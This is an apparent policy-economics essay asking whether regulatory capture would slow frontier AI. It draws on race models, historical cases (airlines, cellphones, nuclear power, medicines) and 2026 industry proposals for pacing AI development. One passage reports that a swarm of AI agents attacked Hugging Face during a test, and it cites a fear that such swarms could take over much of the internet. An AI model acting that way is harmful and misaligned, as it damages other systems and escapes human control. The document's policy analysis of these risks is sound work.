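*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so combining companies should shift resources back toward safety. This changes the third row of the simple race. If the two surviving companies moved a fifth of their effort from speed to safety, each would succeed at a rate of 0.4 a year instead of 0.5, and the average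 wait would rise from 12 months to 15. The paper also finds that giving each company more resources always brings AI sooner, so an incumbent that used its protected profits to buy more chips could cancel some of the delay.

Excluding all but two companies would not reliably slow those two, because they may keep racing each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals that can choose any speed from a full pause to a full race. A safety threshold rises over time, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company is above it. When the two companies are level, both pause if they are only a little above the threshold, but they race if they are far above it.

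*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment on such races. Participants could take unsafe actions that paid more and moved them ahead faster, but made a later setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind led to unsafe choices, whereas Aghion's group predicts that companies far behind will give up. Participants had far less to lose than a company that could lose its market, so the experiment may exaggerate how willing companies are to take risks. Still, it suggests that excluding companies that are behind could remove some of the most reckless competitors.

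### How many rivals matter at the frontier?

In all the models, it matters which companies a rule excludes. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts roughly four frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. It reports that each could plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the previous two or three years. Prices also fell. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and its better successor, GPT-5, in August at $1.25.

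The lead may change hands less often than this suggests. OpenAI had the top model on all four dates in the earlier table of Epoch scores. But it had just released a model on each of those dates, so other developers may have led in between. Different tests also favour different developers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the frontier has become more crowded over time and that usage has spread across more developers, although each developer keeps its own strengths and weaknesses. These findings fit an industry of close rivals better than one with a single developer far ahead.

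Goldstein and Salib say that firms such as DeepSeek and Meta consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. They say catching up is cheap because the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, and because closely matching the frontier takes far less compute than exceeding it. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for the older and weaker GPT-4. The $5 million excludes the research needed to discover the method, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now copy the method without repeating that research.

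These followers arrive after the leaders, so they do not set the pace directly, but they can still push the leaders to hurry. A leader that stops improving has perhaps half a year before someone sells a similar model for much less. In Arrow's terms, the leader gives up less profit by replacing its old product, because that profit would soon disappear anyway.

Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, have argued that AI may nevertheless be a *natural monopoly*, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model costs far more than using it to answer one more question, much as laying railway track costs far more than running one more train. A popular service also collects more data from users, which might help it stay ahead. If this argument is right, competition could disappear even if regulators don't keep rivals out.

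Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. They also argue that user data now matters less, because developers improve models mainly by having them solve problems whose answers a computer can check. The best evidence for their view is that other companies quickly followed the leaders, since a natural monopoly should not attract so many competitors.

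Corrigan is more pessimistic, arguing that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft control the computing power, data and sales channels that other developers need, and could use that control to shut them out. Goldstein and Salib mostly leave these markets aside and accept that the chip industry looks more concentrated. Their evidence on models is strong, but it does not rule out a bottleneck in chips or cloud services, where a few suppliers could limit competition more effectively than a licence would.

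They also suggest that four leaders with quick followers may be "near-optimal" for innovation, citing an early paper by Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea that moderate competition works best. In that paper's model, however, more market power always leads to more research. The inverted U came from the 2005 study. Nobody has measured where AI falls on the curve, and profit margins would be a misleading guide because frontier developers lose money largely by spending so much on research and growth. If AI is near the top of the curve, a small loss of competition would make little difference, because the curve is almost flat there.

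A rule that shut out only start-ups would therefore probably not slow the leading developers at present. OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google, and none of them would lose the resources or the motive to keep improving its models. To have a larger effect, a rule would have to exclude one of the leaders or stop the followers from selling cheap alternatives. In Gan's model, losing one of three leaders greatly slows the other two. But the excluded developer's engineers would probably join its rivals, who would also want its chips, so the real delay would probably be shorter than the model's ten months.

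Excluding start-ups could matter much more over a longer period. Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, according to Goldstein and Salib, because it had invented the design behind today's language models and had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI was then a small non-profit, and Anthropic did not exist. If an expensive licence had kept both out, Google might have faced no close rival and had less reason to turn its invention into products quickly. A licence introduced today could exclude an equally important future competitor, and the resulting delay might not appear for years.

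## Did captured regulators slow earlier technologies?

Industry influence over a regulator helped delay mobile telephones in the United States for years, because several companies stood to lose from them. Similar influence did not stop American airlines from adopting jets quickly, and it did not save the nuclear industry from a collapse in orders. New medicines reach patients late mostly because of the approval rules themselves. Companies in all four industries have needed federal permission for decades, so their record is much longer than that of AI law.

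### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress began regulating airlines' business decisions in 1938. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The system lasted until President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978 (Keller, 2018, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*).

The airlines that already flew the major "trunk" routes kept them. According to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, applicants for a route had to prove that they could already provide the service, which no new airline could do. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1975 that the board had received applications from 79 companies to enter the scheduled domestic business since 1950 and had granted none.

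Airlines that flew only within California were outside the board's control. The legal scholar Michael Levine reported in 1965 that one of them, Pacific Southwest Airlines, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The regulated fare from Boston to Washington, a somewhat longer trip, was $24.65. Most trunk airlines later fought deregulation. The fare gap, this opposition and the ban on newcomers are together good evidence of entry-restricting capture, at least by the 1960s. The evidence is weaker for 1938, when Congress had reason to fear that fare wars would bankrupt a young industry.

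The protected airlines adopted jets even though they already owned propeller aircraft. Pan American began flying jets across the Atlantic in October 1958, American Airlines flew them across the continent three months later, and the other trunk airlines soon followed. The board kept newcomers out, but it left several airlines competing on many of the busiest routes. Because the board fixed fares, an airline could not attract passengers by charging less, so it competed with faster aircraft and more frequent flights.

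Pacific Southwest, an airline with lower fares and no federal protection, did not fly jets until 1965, later than the protected airlines. This makes it hard to argue that protection slowed the switch to jets, but it does not prove that protection sped it up, because Pacific Southwest's flights were short and a jet saves little time on a short flight.

Two other facts limit what we can learn from the jets. The board did not regulate the manufacturers that sold airlines their aircraft, so the case is about adoption, not invention. The 1938 law also barred the board from restricting an airline's choice of equipment, so although it could keep a company off a route, it could not make the airlines already there wait for jets. Capture delayed the deployment of cheap air travel but did not slow the technology itself.

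### Mobile telephones

The first car telephones relied on one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so each conversation occupied a radio channel for miles around. As late as 1976, the telephone company's network in New York could serve only 545 subscribers, according to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*. A cellular system divides the city into small cells, each with its own weak transmitter, so callers a few miles apart can use the same channel. When a caller drives into another cell, a computer passes the call to the next transmitter.

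AT&T's Bell Labs conceived the cellular telephone system in the 1940s, but Americans could not buy cellular service until 1983. In *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, Reason and Davis describe the main steps in between, which involved the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that allocates radio frequencies.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1947 | The FCC turned down AT&T's request to start developing cellular service |
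| 1958 | AT&T asked for frequencies again |
| 1968 | The FCC considered moving part of the television band to mobile radio |
| 1970 | It set aside 64 megahertz for cellular telephones |
| 1974–75 | It cut this to 40 megahertz, for a single system in each city |
| 1977 | It approved a trial in Chicago, 20 months after AT&T applied |
| 1982 | It settled on two competing systems per city, with 20 megahertz each |
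| 1983 | Commercial service began in Chicago |

Television broadcasters were the first major opponents. In 1952 the FCC planned for 2,002 television stations, but ten years later only 603 were on the air. The broadcasters defended the empty channels anyway. According to Reason, they valued the spare frequencies for future use and were confident they could keep new stations from getting them.

About 500 small companies already sold car-telephone service and feared that cellular would ruin them. They bought their radios from Motorola, and a 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T from competing for that business. Motorola therefore lobbied against cellular networks to protect its customers, even while it developed its own cellular equipment.

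AT&T wanted the frequencies but did not pursue them very persistently, because it had a profitable monopoly in ordinary telephones and expected little from mobile ones. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman 1997) mentions an AT&T forecast of about 1 million subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. When Motorola demonstrated a handheld phone in 1973, AT&T, Motorola and the FCC all doubted that many people would want one, according to Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone*.

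The broadcasters' hold on empty channels looks like capture, but the evidence for capture is less clear after 1970. AT&T argued that a single company should serve each city, and the FCC had a good public reason to hesitate before giving AT&T another monopoly. Hausman thinks the commission was avoiding a difficult decision. Its procedures also took time. It first planned to compare detailed engineering proposals, but Davis reports that it switched to a lottery after receiving a large number of applications. More than 90,000 then arrived for the smaller markets alone.

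Lobbying continued once the phones were on sale. Duso (2001), in *Lobbying and Regulation in a Political Economy*, found that cellular companies' lobbying helps explain which markets had price regulation, and that the regulation did not significantly lower prices where it applied.

### How long was the delay, and what did it cost?

Reason's estimate that cellular service was delayed by four decades is too high. The idea dates from the 1940s, but Davis credits microprocessors and computer-controlled switches with making it practical. IEEE-USA InSight also says that Bell Labs engineers needed solid-state electronics and computers to propose a working system. Hausman considers the technology ready by the early 1970s and estimates the delay at seven to ten years.

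A comparison with other countries suggests a shorter delay. Japan opened a commercial cellular network in 1979 and the Nordic countries opened theirs in 1981, so the United States was two to four years behind. If regulation also delayed those networks, which it may have, this comparison understates the American delay.

To estimate the cost, Hausman treated an unavailable service as one whose price is so high that nobody buys it. If demand falls in a straight line from *Q* subscriptions at the actual price *P* to zero at a higher price *P**, consumers gain ½ × *Q* × (*P** − *P*) when the service arrives. The price elasticity *e* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Here *e* = *P* ÷ (*P** − *P*), so the gain equals *PQ* ÷ (2*e*), or annual spending divided by twice the elasticity.

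Hausman estimated an elasticity of 0.51 from prices in the 30 largest markets between 1989 and 1993. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, so the formula gives 24 ÷ 1.02, or about $23.5 billion a year. His own estimates were $24.2 billion with a straight demand line and $49.8 billion with a curved one.

He then estimated how much consumers lost in 1983 because cellular service had not already been available for ten years. Assuming the prices and demand of 1994, he put the loss at $49.8 billion for that year alone. The estimate fell to $33.5 billion if prices were 50 percent higher, and to $16.7 billion if demand was also half as strong. He put the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

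Two economists criticized these figures in comments published with the paper. Ariel Pakes distrusted the curved-line estimate because it depends on how people would behave at prices nobody has observed, but he found the lower figure believable. Gregory Rosston, who then worked for the FCC, pointed out that the price of a handset fell from $2,600 in 1983 to $250 in 1991, so a handset in 1973 would have cost far more than Hausman's 50 percent increase allowed for. Rosston added that a decision in 1974 or 1975 would have given each city one operator instead of the two that the later decision allowed.

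Actual demand also grew slowly at first. Davis reports that the service took until 1987 to reach a million subscribers, even though electronics were much cheaper than in 1973. The $100 billion figure is therefore probably too high, although even a fraction of it would be a large loss.

Hausman's other example is a delay without obvious capture. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer voice messaging through its telephone exchanges. The FCC refused to let the company combine it with ordinary service because it feared that telephone customers would subsidize it, and a court settlement then barred the local companies from offering it at all. The local companies introduced voice messaging in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's count, and by 1994 it was worth about $1.27 billion a year to consumers. Rosston suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission in order to make the telephone companies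 open their networks to competitors. If so, the delay came from an attempt to restrain the incumbents.

*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, also found that when the state moved away from its traditional regulation of telephone profits, new services appeared at three times the rate and the expected approval delay almost vanished. Requiring approval can therefore slow an industry down no matter who influences the regulator.

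### Nuclear power

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress had also capped nuclear companies' liability for accidents. It eventually split the commission, partly because critics objected to the double role, and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Even so, American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 13 between 1975 and 1978. They later cancelled all 13 and placed no new orders for about thirty years.

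The industry's influence did not extend to everyone whose decisions mattered. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take environmental reviews seriously. Opponents of individual plants could also go to court. Even a friendly regulator could not make a utility order a reactor it did not need.

By the mid-1970s, many utilities did not need new nuclear plants. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth averaged less than 3 percent for a decade. At 2.5 percent, demand takes 28 years to double, so a utility could drop many of the plants it had planned. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which nuclear regulation cannot explain. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules, but orders for nuclear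 plants had collapsed four years earlier.

Regulation still raised costs, especially when new requirements forced companies to rebuild parts of unfinished plants. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 12 percent interest for a half-built reactor, each year of delay costs it $240 million, whether an inspector or a slow contractor is to blame. The causes of rising costs are therefore hard to separate. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as engineering and supervision. Both safety rules and poor management added to this work.

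France built dozens of reactors in the same period, so nuclear power could succeed in some countries. But France differed from the United States in much more than its safety rules. A state-owned utility built the French reactors, with a few standard designs and secure financing.

Regulation probably deepened the collapse and made recovery harder, but weak demand and expensive borrowing explain much of its timing. Capture explains little, because the industry did not want rules that made its plants unaffordable. The case shows that an influential industry does not always get rules it can tolerate.

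### Medicines

After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required drugmakers to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for most of the fall.

Other countries also saw fewer new drugs, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. But Britain had also begun to check new drugs for safety, so the effect of regulation as a whole could be larger. Some of the drugs that never reached American patients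 would not have worked.

The approval rules delay every new drug, and drugmakers can have reasons both to oppose and to welcome the delay. A patent keeps running during trials and review. If a drug has a 20-year patent and reaches the market in year 12 instead of year 10, its maker loses two of its ten protected years of sales. The maker of an older drug for the same disease gains two years without competition from it. A large company often has both old drugs to protect and new ones to launch.

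In 1992, drugmakers accepted a law under which they pay fees so that the Food and Drug Administration can hire more reviewers, and review times had roughly halved by the end of the decade. Companies that profited mainly from delay would have had little reason to pay for faster reviews, which suggests that the industry's interest in speed was stronger than its interest in delay.

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, thinks the protection of established drugmakers matters more and warns that AI rules could shelter incumbents in the same way. He offers no figures and exaggerates when he says upstart drug developers hardly exist. Small biotechnology companies discover many new drugs, although they often sell or license them to a large company that can pay for the final trials. The cost of approval therefore seems to affect who sells a drug more than who invents it.

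Frazier's argument about caution is stronger. Drawing on the economist W. Kip Viscusi, he says that regulators tend to treat a new product's risks as worse than the familiar harms it might reduce. A regulator with this bias would delay useful drugs even if no company lobbied it.

Incumbents have a clearer interest in delaying copies. Some brand-name drugmakers have paid generic manufacturers to postpone cheaper versions, a practice that the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could violate antitrust law. Those payments delayed access to drugs that already existed, and they were private deals rather than regulations.

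### Can regulation stop one technology while the rest advance?

Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation has stopped whole technologies without wider disaster, and could do the same to AI. By his account, regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomical in the United States, and the rest of society carried on much as before. He suggests that someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse.

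Heninger was answering people who think a long halt to AI would require a global police state or leave humanity worse off. He also lists geoengineering research, the genetic modification of humans, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, all of which have been rare because of rules or strong opposition. He does not expect innovators to move abroad when one country stops them, because a successful research center is hard to rebuild elsewhere. For example, Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective.

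His nuclear example is weaker than it appears. Utilities finished many previously ordered plants in the 1980s, and the number of operating American reactors rose from about 70 in 1980 to 112 in 1990. Utilities did go a long time without ordering new reactors, but falling demand was a major cause.

We cannot infer from the other examples how often regulation succeeds, because Heninger picked technologies that had stalled. Most of them also had few paying customers. AI companies have very large revenues and can sell each improvement soon after they make it, so they have more reason to resist regulation than a scientist who wants to study geoengineering. Heninger accepts that AI may be harder to stop because people can do the research remotely and send the finished software anywhere, but he replies that only a few companies can make the most advanced hardware, which gives governments something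 to regulate. He also says his evidence supports a pause of about 50 years much better than one of 1,000.

His argument is good evidence that governments can hold back a technology for decades. It is less relevant to capture, since none of his main examples involves an industry that used its influence to stop its own product.

### Which features predict delay?

AI differs from the four older technologies in ways that should affect how much a captured regulator can slow it.

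| Technology | Does entry need a licence? | Do incumbents gain from it? | Can foreign rivals avoid the regulator? | Can others copy the product? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet airliners | Yes, for each route | Yes | No | Not easily | Little for jets, decades for cheap fares |
| Mobile telephones | Yes, for radio frequencies | Several expected to lose | Only abroad | Not without frequencies | About 2 to 10 years |
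| Nuclear power | Yes, for each plant | Reactor makers did, but utilities could buy other plants | Only abroad | Not easily | Decades, partly from weak demand |
| New medicines | Approval for each drug | From their own drugs, not from rivals' | Only abroad | Often, but the law restricts copies | Often years for each drug |
| Frontier AI | Not in the United States or the EU | Mostly yes | Partly | Yes, if the weights are open | None visible so far |

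The need for permission is generally the best predictor of delay, but delay also depends on what the permission covers. The aviation board licensed routes, not jets, while the other three regulators could hold up the new product. For AI, licensing each company would resemble the airline system and might have little effect on the pace of development. Requiring approval for each model or training run would be closer to drug regulation. Proposals to copy aviation, drug or financial regulators could therefore have very different effects. All four older industries needed some kind of permission, so they offer no evidence of what influence does where no permission is needed, as is usually the case in AI today.

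The best predictor of whether capture will delay a technology is whether incumbents gain or lose from it. Airlines used their influence to keep rivals out, but they wanted jets. Broadcasters and car-telephone companies used theirs to keep cellular networks from taking their frequencies or customers. These are only two cases, and cellular networks also needed scarce radio frequencies that other industries already held. Still, the two cases support the view that leading AI developers would not use their influence to block better models of the kind they build.

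AI companies might behave differently if a new method threatened to make their data centers or existing models worthless. Companies can also misjudge their own interests. Motorola resisted cellular networks, but later sold more than 200 million cellphones a year.

Foreign competition may have shortened the American telephone delay. Hausman thinks the delay could have lasted even longer if service abroad had not put pressure on the FCC. Meanwhile, according to Davis, Japanese companies built their own systems and sold them in the Middle East and the Pacific. This competition did not eliminate the delay, because a driver in Chicago could not use a network in Tokyo. An AI company abroad can offer its model over the internet without building anything in the customer's country, so foreign competition should limit a delay in AI more than it did in telephones.

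We can learn least from the older cases about the effects of easy copying. Of the four products, competitors could cheaply copy only medicines, and patents and approval rules held those copies back. People can download an AI model, unlike an airliner or a reactor, so a regulator should find it harder to keep an existing model from users. Copying does less to offset a delay at the frontier, because a model has to be trained before anyone can copy it.

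## Could the leading developers use government to slow down together?

In 2026, some leaders of AI companies asked for rules that would slow the development of better models. This departs from the precedent of regulated American airlines, which used their influence to keep rivals out, not to hold back the jets they wanted to fly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published plans that could hold back their own models.

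An *industry-led slowdown* is one that leading developers ask government to impose on all of them. It is the main exception to the expectation that companies will seek rules that spare their own work.

### Why companies that would rather slow down keep racing

In the earlier example, companies A and B both kept their pace, although both would have been better off slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers.

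The table extends that example with a law that fines any company that does not slow down. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company. All the numbers are invented.

| What the companies do | No law | Expected fine of 1.5 | Expected fine of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their pace | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets −0.5, B gets −0.5 |
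| A keeps its pace, B slows down | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2.5, B gets 0 | A gets 1.5, B gets 0 |
| A slows down, B keeps its pace | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0, B gets 1.5 |
| Both slow down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

With no law, each company does better by keeping its pace, whatever the other does. With an expected fine of 2.5, each does better by slowing down, so both slow down and get 3 each. With an expected fine of 1.5, each company does better by matching the other. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 2.5 by keeping its pace, but if B keeps its pace, A is better off doing the same and risking the fine.

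Enforcement therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. A fine of 5 has an expected value of 2.5 if the regulator catches 50% of violations, but only 1.5 if it catches 30%. This is one reason Amodei wants *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the idea but reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

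Some companies may slow down without the threat of a fine if they have proof that their rivals have slowed too. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company that means this would rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead alone, so its preferences differ from those in the "no law" column.

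Companies that expect to compete for many years might also cooperate without a law. In the example, a company that breaks an informal agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round. If its rival then stops cooperating for good, it gets 1 less in every later round. The company gains nothing overall by breaking the agreement if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But a company that expects the next generation of models to settle the race has few later rounds to lose, so informal cooperation is most likely to fail when the stakes are highest.

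### A cartel has the same problem

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict output or raise prices, and its members have the same temptation to cheat. Suppose two companies sell a product that costs nothing to make, and its price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell.

- If each company sells 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $1,200.
- If each sells 25, the price is $50 and each earns $1,250.
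- If one sells 25 while the other sells 30, the price is $45. The company that sells more earns $1,350 and the other earns $1,125.

Both companies would prefer the agreement to sell 25 units each, but each earns more by selling 30 whatever the other does. A law limiting each company to 25 units would hold both to the agreement. The companies would gain $100 between them, while buyers would lose $550, because some would pay more and others would go without.

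Now suppose the product is dangerous, and selling ten fewer units prevents $700 of harm to the public. After subtracting the buyers' $550 loss, the same law would leave the public $150 better off. We have to know how much harm the limit prevents to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, because the companies' incentives are the same in both cases.

An AI slowdown would limit how quickly models improve, rather than how much developers supply. Subscribers might pay the same monthly price while models improve more slowly and developers spend less on training new ones.

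Competitors may also agree to slow a technology while claiming to serve the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused four American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

### What the developers proposed

The companies' proposals moved from controlling releases toward controlling development. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had earlier preferred such laws because legislators could not yet know which dangers to target or how to test for them. Amodei now wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

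Under this plan, a government agency or an authorized private organization would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. To limit abuse, the power would cover only those four dangers and come with protections against political favoritism. The plan mainly covered releasing models, so it might not have stopped a company from using a blocked model internally to build the next one.

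In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* detailed his proposed standards body, modeled on the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", though Hassabis set no criteria for deciding this.

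The industry would provide most of the money for this body and initially help develop its tests, which would give companies two ways to influence it. Hassabis also proposed protections, including independent experts and open-source representatives on the board and, eventually, secret tests designed without the companies. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so most start-ups would not have to submit anything.

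According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis's essay that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes Hassabis as wanting his proposed watchdog to start work "before year-end".

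By September, Amodei wanted to slow development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from government where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and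 wrote that coordination would let developers take this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The most detailed plan came on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlined a federal law that would slow development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes its five parts:

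- companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it;
- the government or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block training and internal use as well as release;
- companies would admit embedded evaluators;
- a much more capable model could not help improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this wait;
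- models would have to meet stricter safety and security standards as they became more capable, and officials could stop the training or use of those that did not.

OpenAI published a different plan a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

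OpenAI wants to set these limits partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements in step-by-step reasoning. A developer that had reached the limit might therefore keep making its models more useful by training them to reason better.

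The bigger difference between the two plans is who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on standards, but they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. If the companies' payoffs resemble those in the table, an agreement without penalties would probably fail.

### How much would the wait slow development?

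A wait of 60 to 90 days would recur with every major generation of models, so it would work like a lower rate of progress. If a generation normally takes six months (about 180 days) and all work stopped during the wait, each generation would take 240 to 270 days, which is a third to a half longer.

Under the proposed rule, researchers could keep using older models to improve the next generation, so the delay would depend on how much the new model would have helped them. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with its predecessor, then during a wait of *W* days, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken *W*/*g* days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next generation by *W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

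| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Four times as fast | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |
| All research stops during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The 90-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by only 10 percent if the new model makes research a quarter faster, but by 37.5 percent if it makes research four times as fast. The rule would therefore slow development only a little while people and older models could do most of the research, and much more once each new model greatly sped up work on its successor. This fits the rule's purpose. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction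 from running out of control.

Companies might find ways around the rule. A developer could divide one large improvement into several smaller ones, none big enough to trigger a wait. It could also label some of its capability research as safety research, which Anthropic's version of the rule exempts. An evaluator inside the company would be more likely to notice either tactic than an agency that only read the company's reports.

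Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he now likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85.

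His comparison is roughly right, if anything a little generous to Anthropic. Adding 14 days to a 180-day generation reduces the average speed by about 7 percent, from 90 km/h to 83.5, but only if all research stops during those days. If research continues at half the speed the new model would have allowed, the reduction is less than 4 percent, to almost 87 km/h. Häggström supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach extremely dangerous abilities. Over that many, a 14-day wait per generation would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months.

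### Sacks and the charge of capture

In October 2025, well before these proposals, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation. He also blamed the company for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, and he has argued that heavy regulation would hold American companies back in competition with China.

Anthropic could benefit from rules that slow it down if they slowed its competitors more. A law requiring embedded evaluators, for example, would require little change from Anthropic because it already has them. Anthropic could also save money on training if all companies slowed equally. If Sacks is right on both counts, this would be a case of capture that slows AI.

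Other critics repeated the charge after the November essay. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that regulating frontier developers would let these incumbents, which can afford large legal teams, write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had not considered how anyone would control the officials who could switch a model off.

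Whether the wait would shut out newcomers depends on which models it covers. If it covers only models that surpass the best existing one, the leader has to wait while its followers catch up, which helps newcomers. If it covers every model near the frontier, followers have to wait too, and the leader keeps more of its lead. Amodei's principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up far behind would face the wait only once it had almost caught up.

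In his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the government's blocking power to four dangers and called for protection against arbitrary decisions. Those limits would help control officials, but his November plan would let them stop training as well as releases, and an agency could extend the wait. An administration could use these powers against a company it disliked.

Amodei also answers the charge that Anthropic wants weak rules. thezvi quotes him as saying that federal law should leave states free to go further "in most areas", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to escape regulation would probably ask for the opposite. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill, parts of which it has promised to rewrite, would have overridden some state laws, and a private draft is usually better evidence than an essay of what a company would accept.

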